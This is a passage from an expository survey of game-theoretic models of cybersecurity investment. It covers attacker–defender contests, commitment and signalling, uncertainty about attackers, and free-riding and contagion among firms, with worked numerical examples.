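Both sides do best when the weaker side moves first, because it then holds back and the stronger side can win with less effort. Morgan and Várdy (2005), in *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, credit this result to two papers from the early 1990s, by Baik and Shogren and by Leininger, in which the players choose when to move and the weaker side moves first. Hausken and colleagues also find that a defender and a terrorist sometimes prefer the same order of moves.

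A firm can rarely choose to wait for the attacker to move first, though. Zhuang and Bier leave out the attacker-first game because it mostly describes tactics during an attack, such as catching the intruder. A strong defender can probably come closest to moving second by keeping some of its budget for responding once an attack has started. This works only if money spent at that point can still prevent the loss.

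Committing first has the effects described here only if the attacker sees the defender's budget. Morgan and Várdy show that the advantage disappears if the attacker must pay even a small amount to see it.

Dixit's pattern also depends on the contest success function. In the ratio form, more effort by the leading side makes each unit of the other side's effort less productive. Sorokin and Matros (2026), in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*, call this *suppression* and note that standard lottery contests assume it. They study a different function that also allows *empowerment*, where the leading side's effort makes the other side's effort more productive. In such a contest, a strong defender that spent more would encourage its attacker to spend more too, so it would have a reason to limit its spending.

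### What happens to an undefended firm

Under the ratio form, a firm that spends nothing on defence is certain to be breached even if the attacker spends only a cent. The formula also has a jump at zero. If neither side spends anything, the usual convention gives each a 50% chance of winning, but if one side spends even the smallest amount while the other spends nothing, its chance rises to 100%.

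Hirshleifer thought that this was a serious flaw, because it means that neither peace nor surrender can ever be an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and both happen in the world. He proposed a *difference form*, in which only the gap between the two efforts matters:

breach probability = 1/(1 + e^(k(D − A)))

The constant k measures how much a given lead is worth. Hirshleifer argues that this form suits conflicts where the loser keeps something, either because it has places to hide or because the winner gets tired or distracted.

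In one of his examples, k is 0.04, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. If we treat the first as the defender, the two forms give:

| | Ratio form | Difference form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defender's spending | 64 | 65.8 |
| Attacker's spending | 16 | 0 |
| Breach probability | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Defender's total expected cost | 144 | 92.6 |
| Attacker's expected profit | 4 | 6.7 |

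In Hirshleifer's model, the attacker does better by surrendering, and it still wins 7% of the time without doing anything. That is reasonable for a small country that gives in to a large one and keeps part of its territory, but it's hard to see what it would mean for a data breach. If both sides value the prize at 100, neither spends anything, and the firm loses its data half the time although nobody has attacked it.

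Corchón raises a different objection, that the result depends on the units. Switching from dollars to cents changes the probabilities unless k changes as well. A $1 million lead also has the same effect when the budgets are $101 million and $100 million as when they are $2 million and $1 million.

A better repair for security is to add a constant B to the bottom of the ratio form:

breach probability = A/(A + D + B)

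B stands for the security the target already has, as in the example by Zhuang and Bier. Jia and colleagues describe the same kind of term as a third player, Nature, whose effort is fixed and who sometimes wins. With this term included, there is no breach without an attack, and an undefended firm has some chance of surviving a weak attack.

With the constant B, total protection is D + B. The defender wants the same total as before, so it buys only the difference between that total and B. For example, a defender with L = 100, R = 1 and d = 1 had a budget of 25 without B. It spends 15 if B is 10, and nothing if B is 25 or more. An attacker never attacks if G/c is no larger than B, even in the simultaneous game. The original formula therefore overstates the budget of any firm whose systems are already reasonably secure.

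### How decisive the spending is

Tullock's formula also has a more general version:

breach probability = A^m/(A^m + D^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive a lead in effort is. If the defender puts in twice the attacker's effort, the attacker succeeds 41% of the time when m = 0.5, 33% when m = 1 and 20% when m = 2. Jia and colleagues interpret a low m as a noisy contest, in which luck matters more than effort. As m grows without limit, the contest becomes an auction in which both sides pay their bids and the higher bidder always wins.

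In the simultaneous game, the ratio of the efforts is still R, whatever m is. The breach probability becomes 1/(1 + R^m), and the defender spends m·L·R^m/(1 + R^m)². Here are the results for L = 100 and R = 1.5:

| Exponent m | Defensive spending | Breach probability | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 0.45 | 57.3 |
| 1 | 24.0 | 0.40 | 64.0 |
| 1.5 | 34.2 | 0.35 | 69.5 |

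A more decisive contest helps the stronger defender win more often, but it also makes both sides spend more, and here the defender ends up worse off. If m rises much above 1.5, the attacker can no longer profit at these effort levels. It would rather quit, but then the defender would cut its budget and the attacker would come back. No pair of fixed budgets is then an equilibrium, so both sides have to choose their budgets at random.

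The exponent m also determines whether deterrence is possible. When m is below 1, no defence budget can stop the attacker completely, because the first bit of attack effort has a very high return however strong the defence is. When m = 1, the defender needs an effort of G/c to deter the attacker, as before. When m = 2, half that effort is enough, because a small attack achieves almost nothing and a large one costs too much.

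This can make moving first very valuable even when the sides are evenly matched. With m = 2, R = 1 and L = 100, each side in the simultaneous game spends half its stake and wins half the time, so the defender's total cost is 100, the same as if it had given up. If the defender commits first, it can deter the attacker by spending just over 50. Possajennikov's result doesn't apply here because returns to effort are no longer always diminishing.

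The leader's total cost in this example has the same dip and hump as in Ebel and Mitra's model. It is 100 with no defence, falls to about 96 at a budget of 10, and climbs back to 100 as the budget approaches 50. Then the attacker quits and the cost drops by half. A defender who raised its budget in small steps would stop at around 10 and pay almost twice as much as it needed to.

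## What each side knows, and how it learns

The defender in the models so far knows the attacker's prize and costs, and can work out how the attacker will respond to any defensive budget. Most firms know much less. They have a log of last year's incidents and perhaps a consultant's report on who attacks their industry, and they set a budget by guessing how hard attackers will try.

*Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment* (Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue, 2008) compares a decision-theoretic approach to setting a firm's security budget with two games. In the decision-theoretic approach, the firm estimates the hacker's effort and chooses the best budget for that estimate. In the games, the firm treats the hacker as an opponent and either sets its budget at the same time as the hacker chooses effort or commits to a budget first. Committing first gives the firm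 the highest payoff. The simultaneous game also gives it a higher payoff than the decision-theoretic approach, unless the firm's estimate is close enough to the hacker's actual effort.

Committing first can't do worse than estimating, since the leader could always choose the same budget. The ratio-form contest from the previous section, which is simpler than their model, gives one reason why estimating could beat the simultaneous game.

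Suppose a firm faces a loss of 100, a unit cost of 1 and a price of deterrence of 25, so R = 4. If it expects an attack effort of Â, its best budget is 10√Â − Â. Suppose also that the attacker sees this budget and responds.

| Estimated attack effort | Budget | Actual attack effort | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 49 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 36 |
| 16 | 24 | 0.5 | 26 |
| 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
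| 64 | 16 | 4 | 36 |
| 81 | 9 | 6 | 49 |

A firm that expects 4 is correct, and the result is the same as in the simultaneous game. A firm that expects 16 spends more than it would if it knew the true value, but the extra spending deters most of the attack. A firm that expects 25 deters the attacker completely, though by accident. A firm that expects 81 considers defense hopeless and cuts its budget.

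In this example, any estimate from 4 to 64 does at least as well as the simultaneous game, so the exception covers a wide but lopsided range. The exception disappears when the two sides are evenly matched, because the simultaneous budget is then the best available.

### Learning from last year's attacks

Cavusoglu and colleagues also let the firm learn. If it uses the effort it has observed to estimate future effort, the gap between the decision-theoretic result and the game's result shrinks over time. Here is the same firm, starting with an estimate of 1 and then using each year's actual effort as the next year's estimate:

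| Year | Estimate | Budget | Actual effort | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 9.0 | 6.0 | 49.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 18.5 | 3.0 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 14.3 | 4.6 | 38.6 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 16.8 | 3.7 | 34.8 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 15.5 | 4.2 | 36.8 |
| Eventually | 4.0 | 16.0 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

Once the estimate stops changing, each side is at a best response to the other, which is a Nash equilibrium. A firm with good data can therefore reach the equilibrium of the simultaneous game without knowing the attacker's prize or costs, or any game theory. Learning this way costs the firm about 11 in total, nearly all of it in the first year.

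But the firm settles at a cost of 36, when deterrence would cost only 25. A firm that learns this way can't find the budget that deters attacks, because it cuts its budget after a year without attacks. Its records also contain no evidence about budgets it has never tried.

Cavusoglu and colleagues point out that how much the firm loses before it settles depends on how it learns. In the ratio form, a firm that looks only at last year's attack effort never settles if R is above about 5.8. It cuts spending after a quiet year, the cut attracts an attack, and the swings continue. If the firm instead averages last year's attack effort with its previous estimate, it settles as long as R is below about 13.9. Both rules require that the firm can measure attack effort, including failed attempts, and that the attacker's prize and costs stay the same long enough for the firm to learn.

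### When to show a defence and when to hide it

A defence can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. In Ebel and Mitra's worked example (v = 0.75, L = G = 10, all other parameters equal to 1), a firm with a visible budget spends 6.88 and faces no attacks. If the attacker can't see the budget, the two sides are in effect playing a simultaneous game. The firm then spends 2.94, the attacker makes about 3.5 attempts and succeeds 53% of the time, and the firm's total expected cost is 8.20.

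Nizovtsev and Cremonini (2007), in *Role of Signaling in Information Warfare*, find that security measures are more effective when attackers know how well each target is protected. In their model, rational attackers put more effort into less protected targets, so a firm with good defences benefits when attackers can tell that it has them. Cremonini and Nizovtsev (2006), in *Understanding and influencing attackers’ decisions*, warn that a firm that ignores this benefit will invest too little or in the wrong places.

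They also find that well-protected firms have more reason to reveal their security than poorly protected ones. Adding a second type of firm to the worked example illustrates this. Suppose half of all firms have a vulnerability of 0.75 and half have one of 0.05, which is low enough to deter an informed attacker. An attacker that can't tell them apart makes about 1.6 attempts on each firm.

| Vulnerability | Expected loss, attacker informed | Expected loss, attacker uninformed |
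| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.75 | 9.3 | 8.9 |

The strong firm would pay up to 0.8 to prove its strength. The weak firm gains 0.4 from the attacker's uncertainty, because the attacker makes fewer attempts on it than if it knew the firm was weak.

It is hard for a firm to prove that its security is strong, since any firm can write on its website that it takes security seriously. A useful signal is one that a weak firm can't copy without hurting itself, such as inviting outsiders to break in and publishing what they find. Once strong firms send that signal, attackers can infer that firms that don't are weak. The 2007 paper concludes that the ability to signal makes defenders better off overall. The later version by Cremonini and Nizovtsev makes a more qualified claim and discusses conditions under which it may do so.

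*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) also supports disclosure. Its defender divides protection among several locations without knowing which one the attacker values most, and prefers a public allocation to a secret one.

A defender that can't watch all its systems at once does better to keep secret which ones it is watching. Suppose a firm has two equally valuable systems and one team of investigators, which can watch one system each night and catches any intruder there. If the firm announces where the team will be tonight, the attacker chooses the other system and always succeeds. If the firm tosses a coin to decide and keeps the result secret, it catches the attacker half the time, even if the attacker knows about the coin toss.

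Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), in *A Model for Evaluating IT Security Investments*, apply the same idea to alarms. An intrusion detection system flags suspicious users, and the firm decides how often to pay for a manual check. In their numerical example, it checks 56% of the flagged cases and none of the others. A dishonest user who knows this rate still doesn't know whether the firm will check his case.

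They also note that some hackers want the challenge of breaking into a well-protected system. A visible defence makes breaking in more rewarding for these hackers, as well as harder. Publicising defences therefore suits firms whose attackers want money better than firms whose attackers want a reputation.

Governments can also signal their ability to retaliate. Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022), in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, study a defender that can't always tell who attacked it and can't prove how strong its retaliation would be. Even noisy signals of that strength can deter an attacker in some of the game's equilibria. Few firms have this option, because they can't lawfully retaliate.

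### Not knowing who is attacking

A firm may know how its attackers think but not how skilled they are. Game theorists model this uncertainty with a *Bayesian game*, in which a player assigns a probability to each type of opponent it might face. *Bayesian Games for Optimal Cybersecurity Investment with Incomplete Information on the Attacker* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2022) uses one to set the cybersecurity budget for a piece of industrial equipment, such as a workstation in a nuclear power plant.

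A breach costs the defender $1,000 and is worth the same to the attacker. The probability of a breach has the form that Zhuang and Bier used:

P = a / [α(a + d + 5)]

where a is attack effort, d is defensive spending and the 5 is the security already in place. A skilled attacker has α = 5, so it can't succeed more than 20% of the time. An unskilled one has α = 10, which halves that limit. The defender thinks there is a 60% chance that its attacker is skilled. Neither side sees the other's choice.

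In equilibrium, the defender spends $34, a skilled attacker would spend $49 and an unskilled one $23. The defender's total expected cost is $116. Solving the same game for a defender who knows the type shows how much the uncertainty matters:

| What the defender knows | Defensive spending | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker is skilled | $45 | $145 |
| Attacker is unskilled | $20 | $70 |
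| 60% chance of skilled | $34 | $116 |

If the defender always knew the attacker's type, its cost would average $115. It should therefore pay only about $1, less than 1% of its total cost, for perfect intelligence about who is attacking.

The strategic response has little effect here either. If both types of attacker kept the effort they would choose with no added defence, the best budget would be about $33 instead of $34.

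When the defender becomes more confident that the attacker is skilled, it spends more, which leads an unskilled attacker to reduce its effort and a skilled one to increase it. An unskilled attacker gains when skilled attackers become less capable, because the defender then spends less.

Zhao and colleagues also find that the defender shouldn't invest when the loss is below about $120, though their formulas give $128. Skilled attackers start attacking at a loss of $25, and unskilled attackers at $50. Below the investment threshold, the defender does best to tolerate these attacks.

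All of this assumes that the attacker knows what the defender believes, and that the defender has considered the right types of attacker. A state-backed group that doesn't care about money differs from a criminal in more than skill, so changing α won't turn a model of one into a model of the other.

### Acting on a wrong estimate

In the model by Zhao and colleagues, a firm that misjudges its attacker's skill still does fairly well. If it prepares for an unskilled attacker but faces a skilled one who adjusts to its small budget, its total cost is $149 instead of $145.

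Mistakes are more expensive in Ebel and Mitra's model, because the firm is aiming at a threshold. Here are four errors for the worked example:

| What the firm believes | What is true | Budget | Total expected cost | Lowest possible cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G = 10 | G = 5 | 6.88 | 6.88 | 3.14 |
| G = 10 | G = 20 | 6.88 | 11.88 | 9.64 |
| L = 10 | L = 7 | 6.88 | 6.88 | 6.49 |
| L = 7 | L = 10 | 0.25 | 9.16 | 6.88 |

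A firm that overestimates the prize deters the attacker but spends more than twice what it needed to. A firm that underestimates the prize by half pays the full 6.88 and still has an even chance of a breach. This leaves it worse off than if it had spent nothing, which would have cost 9.64.

An error in estimating the loss L is harmless unless it changes the decision whether to deter, because the cost of deterrence doesn't depend on L. When it does change the decision, underestimating L is much worse than overestimating it.

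This is awkward for firms because they usually know more about their own loss, L, than about the attacker's gain, G. A finance department can estimate what a week of downtime would cost, but it has much less idea what a stolen customer list sells for or how many similar victims a gang can rob with the same tools.

### Waiting to see which weakness is attacked

A firm that can spend again later can also deal with uncertainty by waiting for attacks to show where it is vulnerable. *The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a system with 25 possible routes of attack, each with its own defence. In every round, the defender chooses which defences to buy, and the attacker uses the cheapest route still open if it is profitable.

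In one example, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The cheapest attack is expected to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. If the defender knows these costs exactly, it buys 11 defences. The cheapest remaining attack then costs $26,000, and attacks stop.

A defender who is unsure of the costs might block the wrong routes. The table shows the number of defences it buys at the start, as uncertainty (σ) grows:

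| Uncertainty σ | One chance to invest | Rounds with an attack | Can invest again later | Rounds with an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who can invest only once buys an extra defence when it is slightly uncertain about which routes are cheap to attack. When uncertainty is high, it buys none, because it would have to block almost every route to be sure of blocking the cheap ones. At an uncertainty of σ = 1, a defender who can invest again later starts with fewer defences and fixes the weaknesses the attacker finds. It suffers more attacks but wastes less money, so its return on security spending is 53%, compared with 31% for the defender who invests once.

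The attacker's strategic behaviour raises the defender's budget here. One defence would permanently stop an attacker who always used the same route, but this attacker switches routes until none is profitable. Being able to wait lowers the defender's initial budget when uncertainty is moderate and raises it when uncertainty is high, where a defender who could not wait would buy nothing.

Böhme and Moore give British payment cards as an example. When banks replaced signatures with PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But they hadn't foreseen how quickly criminals would turn to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card. Many banks later began to issue PIN readers for online payments.

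Waiting is a bad idea if a single breach could ruin the firm, or if most of the harm falls on other people. Böhme and Moore acknowledge that the defender in their model counts only its own costs. They also find that large upfront costs increase early investment when uncertainty is moderate. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) adds another reason to spend early. In its extension of the model, secure software development before release reduces the defender's uncertainty about vulnerabilities and makes attacks more expensive.

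### Taking back control

Böhme and Moore's defender sees each attack and can fix the weakness behind it, but some intruders stay hidden for months. *FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this situation as a contest for control of a single resource, such as a password, a server or an entire network. Either side can take control at any time by making a move, which has a cost. Neither side sees the other's moves, and each learns who was in control only when it moves. Each side tries to maximize its time in control minus the cost of its moves.

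In the simplest version, each side moves at regular intervals, starting at a random time. Suppose resetting a server costs the defender the value of one day of control, and breaking in costs the attacker the value of four. In equilibrium, the defender resets the server every 8 days and the attacker breaks in every 32 days. The attacker controls the server an eighth of the time, which just covers the cost of its break-ins. In general, the player with the more expensive moves has a net benefit of zero.

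The 8-day interval between resets follows from the attacker's cost. A break-in lasts until the next reset, which is 4 days away on average, and 4 days of control are worth exactly what a break-in costs. If the defender commits to resetting slightly more often, break-ins lose money and the attacker gives up. The defender then always controls the server, and its net benefit rises from 75% to nearly 87.5% of the value of free, permanent control.

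If break-ins came every 32 days whatever the defender did, the defender would still reset every 8 days. So the attacker's response doesn't change the defender's equilibrium budget, and deterrence requires only a slightly larger one. This depends on cheap resets, and van Dijk and colleagues recommend resetting often only for defenders whose resets cost much less than the attacker's break-ins. That is why they see promise in virtual machines, which a firm can quickly rebuild from a clean copy.

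An attacker that learns when the last reset took place can break in immediately after each one and keep control for almost the full interval, so the defender has to reset every 4 days to drive it out. Passwords have this problem because an attacker can find out whether a stolen one still works by trying to log in. The defender, though, doesn't learn from a reset whether anybody had stolen the password.

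Van Dijk and colleagues show that the defender can make this knowledge useless by resetting at random intervals, chosen so that the time since the last reset does not help predict the next one. The attacker's best reply is then to ignore what it has learned and break in at regular intervals. As with the alarms, the defender can reveal how often it acts, but not when.

### Attackers who share what they know

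Attackers also learn from each other. In Ghose and Hausken's contest, described earlier, two hackers shared tips in a single period, and the firm's budget didn't change. *When Hackers Talk* (Mookerjee, Mookerjee and colleagues, 2011) examines how to manage security over time as attack rates vary and knowledge spreads among hackers.

A simple way to see how spreading knowledge affects the budget is to treat it as wear on the defence. In the one-sided model by Krutilla and colleagues, faster wear raises r + δ, the yearly cost of holding a unit of security. In the worked example, r + δ was 0.30 and the best stock of security was 4, which cost 1.2 a year to hold. If hackers' shared discoveries raise r + δ to 0.50, the best stock falls to 2.9, which leaves the firm less well protected, but the yearly cost of holding it rises to 1.4.

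That calculation leaves out the hackers' decisions. *Information Security Investment When Hackers Disseminate Knowledge* includes them in a *differential game*, in which a firm and a hacker keep adjusting their investment as knowledge spreads. The hacker invests the most when both sides move simultaneously. The firm invests the most when it moves first, just as moving first raised a strong defender's investment in the one-period contest.

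### Who invests first

In the models discussed so far, the order of moves is fixed in advance. In *Rational Theory of Information Security Battle*, Goto and Tatsumi (2016) let it depend on when each side finds investment worthwhile. They call their game zero-sum because the attacker gains exactly what the firm loses, although both sides also pay for their investments.

In the first, static version of the model, the defender has a Class II breach function from Gordon and Loeb, and the attacker's investment increases the amount it can take in a successful attack. When the attacker invests more, each unit of defence protects more money, so the defender's best budget rises above the Gordon-Loeb level. More defence lowers the attacker's best investment, because it makes a successful attack less likely.

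In the dynamic version, the threat level fluctuates randomly, and each side can invest once, whenever it chooses. An investment can't be undone, so each side has a reason to wait until the threat is high enough to justify it. (Economists call this a *real options* problem, by analogy with financial options.) But waiting gives the other side a chance to move first.

In the model's base case, the defender is ready to move first when the threat reaches 6.65, and it invests 2.53. The attacker has no reason to pre-empt it. If attack tools become twice as efficient, the attacker is ready to move first at a threat of 3.60, while the defender now waits until 6.85. The defender still invests 2.53, even when attack tools are five times as efficient. The model's formulas give the same investment against a threat that never invests, so the attacker's strategy changes who moves first but not how much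 the defender invests.

In Goto and Tatsumi's model, a very vulnerable firm invests later than the attacker. With an initial vulnerability of 0.9, the firm would need to invest 16.63 and isn't ready to do so until the threat reaches 28.4. The attacker needs to invest only 2.53 and is ready when the threat reaches 2.5. Goto and Tatsumi conclude that vulnerable firms should nevertheless move first, even though it is expensive for them.

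## Several targets and several defenders

Most of the models so far have a single system, which the defender protects and the attacker targets. A real firm has many systems, and a criminal who finds one of them well defended can try another or move on to a different firm. This *displacement* changes the value of a unit of defence. The effect depends on who owns the next target, because a firm still pays for the damage if the attack moves to another of its own systems, but not if it moves to another firm.

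### One defender, several targets

Suppose a firm has a customer database worth 10 and a staff directory worth 4. An attacker can attack one of them once, at no cost, and gains whatever the firm loses. An attack on a system with z units of defence succeeds with probability 1/(z + 1). With no defence, the attacker expects to gain 10 from the database and 4 from the directory, so it attacks the database.

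The firm should therefore put its first money into the database. Once it has spent 1.5 there, both systems are worth 4 to the attacker, and from then on it has to strengthen them together:

| Total budget | Spent on database | Spent on directory | Attacker's return, database | Attacker's return, directory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.57 | 0.43 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
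| 8 | 6.14 | 1.86 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The same reasoning works for any number of targets. If the firm has spent money on a target that isn't among the most attractive, the attacker won't choose it, so the firm can lower its expected loss by moving some of that money to the most attractive targets. The best allocation therefore gives the attacker the same return, W, from every defended target. The firm spends nothing on a target that would return less than W even without defence.

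In this example, a defended target with prize G needs G/W − 1 units of defence. Adding these up for a total budget C gives

W = (sum of the defended prizes) / (number of defended targets + C)

With a budget of 3, W is 2.8. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) applies the same principle to protecting many sites. The defender spends to lower the attacker's best payoff.

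A one-sided firm would divide the money differently. If it thought both systems were equally likely to be attacked, it would put 2.06 into the database and 0.94 into the directory, and expect to lose 2.7. The attacker would then choose the database, and the firm would lose 3.3 on average.

Even if the attacker's gains differ from the firm's losses, the attacker's returns still determine where the attack goes. The firm then wants the target that would hurt it least to stay slightly more attractive to the attacker than the others, which is why the firm with the customer records and the factory had to start with the factory.

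### How a second target can remove the case for defence

So far the total budget has been fixed. If the firm can choose its budget and the database is its only system, the best budget is 2.16. If it also has the directory, the best budget falls to 1.74, because once both systems are equally attractive to the attacker, the firm has to spend on both to reduce its expected loss further.

Defense gets harder as the number of valuable targets grows. If the firm has N databases worth 10 each and the attacker can still attack only one, the best total budget is √(10N) − N. This is 2.16 for one database, about 2.5 for two or three, 2.1 for five and zero for ten. Using a more general model, Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson similarly find that as the number of locations grows, a defender can reduce the chance of a successful attack at a reasonable cost only if the number of valuable locations stays limited.

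In Ebel and Mitra's model, one extra target can reduce a firm's best defence budget to zero. With one system, the firm in the worked example should spend 6.88 to deter the attacker, because its expected loss would otherwise be 9.28. If it has a second, identical system and the attacker has time to attack only one of the two, deterrence costs 13.76, which is more than the loss it would prevent. Smaller budgets don't pay off either. One unit of defence on each system costs 2 and lowers the expected loss by at most 1.56.

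This is a strong argument for measures that protect every system at once. If a purchase such as a better login procedure strengthens both systems for the price of strengthening one, the attacker has no easier target to switch to, and the original budget of 6.88 is right again.

### A target can be too secure

In the model by Bier and her colleagues, the defender doesn't know which target the attacker values most. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), an early summary of the work, explains that this uncertainty gives the defender a reason to hedge. Earlier models had often advised putting all the money into one or a few targets.

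The model also implies that a defender may want to turn down free security. Suppose a firm has two databases, each of which would cost it 10 if stolen. It can't get the success rate of an attack on the second below 50%. The attacker's value for each database is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some common maximum, and the attacker always attacks one of them. The firm can set the success rate on the first database at no cost:

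| Success rate, first database | Chance that the attacker picks it | Firm's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 5.0 |
| 25% | 25% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 10% | 4.6 |
| 0% | 0% | 5.0 |

At 25%, the first database still draws a quarter of the attacks, and most of those fail. If the firm makes it perfectly secure, every attack goes to the second database, and the firm is no better off than when both were equally weak. Bier shows that any asset, however important, can be protected too much relative to the others. She adds that an occasional small attack can be a sign of a good defence.

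The result depends on the attacker having no better option than attacking one of the two databases. If the attacker might instead attack another firm or not attack at all, the owner gains by making both databases less attractive.

Bier's main practical criticism was of American spending against terrorism. Congress had guaranteed every state 0.75% of the money for state preparedness grants, regardless of the state's size or risk. A separate programme for high-risk cities grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. In her model, money spent on minor targets is wasted if nobody would have attacked them, and it also makes an attack on a major target more likely. Companies that require the same controls on every system, however minor, make a similar mistake, unless the minor systems give access to the major ones.

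### Two owners instead of one

Suppose the two identical systems in the worked example belong to different firms. The attacker still attacks only one, and picks the weaker.

If neither firm spends anything, each has an incentive to spend a little, because the attacker would then target the other firm. The other firm then has an incentive to spend slightly more. They keep raising their spending until both spend 6.88 and the attacker quits. Neither firm then wants to spend less, because it would become the only target, and a lone target does best to spend 6.88.

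The two firms together pay 13.76, but their combined expected loss would have been 9.28 if they had spent nothing. A single owner of both systems would therefore choose no added defence. Each firm's budget is still correct from its own point of view, because the firm counts an attack on its neighbour as an attack avoided.

These results depend on the attacker's limited capacity. If the attacker can attack both firms, as an automated attack can, neither firm's defence affects the other. Doing nothing would cost them 18.56 together, so spending 13.76 is right for each firm and for the pair. This kind of over-investment is more plausible against a ransomware gang with a small staff, which has to choose its victims, than against software that tries every address on the internet.

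In *Secure or Insure?*, Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008) study a more extreme version, the *weakest-target* game, in which an attacker always compromises the least protected firm and leaves the others alone. Each firm wants to spend just more than the lowest budget, so no set of fixed budgets is stable and firms choose their budgets at random.

By their formulas, ten firms that would each lose 10 if attacked spend 9 each on average. (This assumes that full protection would cost at least 10 and that insuring against the loss isn't worthwhile.) Together they spend 90, and one of them still loses 10. A planner would leave one firm unprotected and have the other nine spend a token amount, for a total cost of about 10, including the loss. The planner could also set up a *honeypot*, a decoy system for the attacker to break into instead of a real firm.

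Firms in the game can also reduce the damage from an attack, for example with backups. If backups cost 4 and cover the whole loss, each firm's expected cost falls from 10 to 4. Backups don't divert the attacker to other firms, so they don't push those firms to spend more, as measures that block attacks do.

The spending achieves so little because the probability of an attack is fixed in this game. In the two-firm example, by contrast, the race ends with the attacker giving up.

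### Protection that also shields others

Much of the literature is about the opposite problem, underinvestment. If one firm's security also protects its neighbours, the firm pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit, so it spends too little. Economists call security a *public good* in this case, and they call a firm that relies on its neighbours' spending a *free-rider*.

Hal Varian analysed three forms of this problem in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, and Grossklags and colleagues extend them to many firms that can also insure themselves. The forms differ in how individual efforts combine:

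- Under *total effort*, everyone's protection depends on the average effort.
- Under *weakest link*, it depends on the least careful participant, as when one stolen password opens a shared network.
- Under *best shot*, it depends on the most careful one, as when a single strong firewall covers everybody.

Suppose ten firms under total effort each have an expected loss of 10, and full protection costs a firm 2. If one firm buys it, average protection rises by a tenth and each of the ten firms saves 1. The group gains 10, but the buyer pays 2 and saves only 1, so no firm buys. Each firm is left with an expected loss of 10, which they could all have avoided by paying 2 each. In general, a firm in a group of N protects itself under total effort only if the cost is below 1/N of its expected loss, so firms in larger groups are less likely to protect themselves. A planner would protect every firm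 whenever the cost per firm is below the whole expected loss.

Under weakest link, a firm is willing to match the others' protection but has no reason to exceed it. All ten firms may settle on full protection or on very little. Protection in large groups is fragile. If each of 100 participants has a 1% chance of neglecting security, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. A participant who expects such neglect will stop spending on protection and buy backups instead.

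Under best shot, one firm should do all the protecting, but each would rather another did it. Grossklags and colleagues therefore find no stable outcome in which any firm invests in protection, even though protecting everyone is cheapest in this case.

The right policy therefore depends on the spillover. A subsidy for security, or a rule that makes firms pay for harm to others, helps when one firm's protection also shields its neighbours. In the two-firm race, a subsidy would only lead the firms to spend more on outdoing each other.

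### Attacks that spread through a network

*Network security and contagion* (Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar, 2016) models how a firm's security can protect and endanger its neighbours at the same time. Each agent in a network, such as a computer or a firm, chooses a probability q of being immune. An attack starts at one agent and spreads through any connected agents that aren't immune.

When the attack starts at a random place, investment mostly helps others, because an immune agent stops the infection from passing through. Agents who all occupy equivalent positions therefore invest too little. In some other networks, a firm whose neighbours protect themselves badly may have to spend more than it would in the best overall arrangement. In the earlier version by Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), the conditions for too little investment include costs that rise steeply enough and a network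 that is either symmetric or locally tree-like.

A firm's position in the network matters for a related reason. Acemoglu and colleagues call a firm a *gatekeeper* if an infection must pass through it to reach another firm. A firm behind good gatekeepers has little reason to invest. But its investment matters more to the rest of the network when it is a gatekeeper for more firms, so the firms whose security matters most to others don't necessarily have the strongest reason to protect themselves.

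A strategic attacker sees how much every agent has invested and chooses which one to attack first. In the model, attacking an agent with probability φ costs the attacker θφ²/2, so an attacker with a high θ spreads its attacks almost evenly, while one with a low θ can concentrate on the weakest agent. When the attacker is strategic, an agent's investment also pushes attacks towards other agents.

The paper's example has two linked agents. If attacks were random, the model's equations say that each would choose an immunity of 0.59, while 0.63 would be best for the pair. With a strategic attacker, Acemoglu and colleagues report that each chooses 0.66, slightly too much. (The attack cost they state implies about 0.71, which would make the excess larger.)

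For two linked agents, one can work out exactly when this happens. Suppose the first agent raises its immunity a little. The second benefits because an attack that starts at the first is less likely to get through. It is harmed because more attacks now start with it directly, where the first agent's immunity can't help. The harm is larger than the benefit if

θ < q/2

so at an immunity of 0.63, agents over-invest if θ is below about 0.32. Both a precise attacker and well-protected agents make over-investment more likely. For larger networks in which all positions are equivalent, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that agents always invest too little if θ is at least 1. Over-investment needs an attacker that can aim more cheaply than that.

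De Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting shared information in networks*, also question whether agents who share confidential information under-invest in security. A leak at one agent exposes the others' secrets, which is a reason to expect too little security. But when an attacker targets the least protected agent, each agent has a reason to be better protected than the others.

### Network design and central control

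In *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks* (Goyal and Vigier, 2014), a single designer chooses both the network's links and its defences before an adversary attacks. In a wide range of cases, the best design is a star, in which every outer system connects only to a central one, with all the defence at the centre. An intruder who takes over an outer system must then get through the defended centre to reach any other system.

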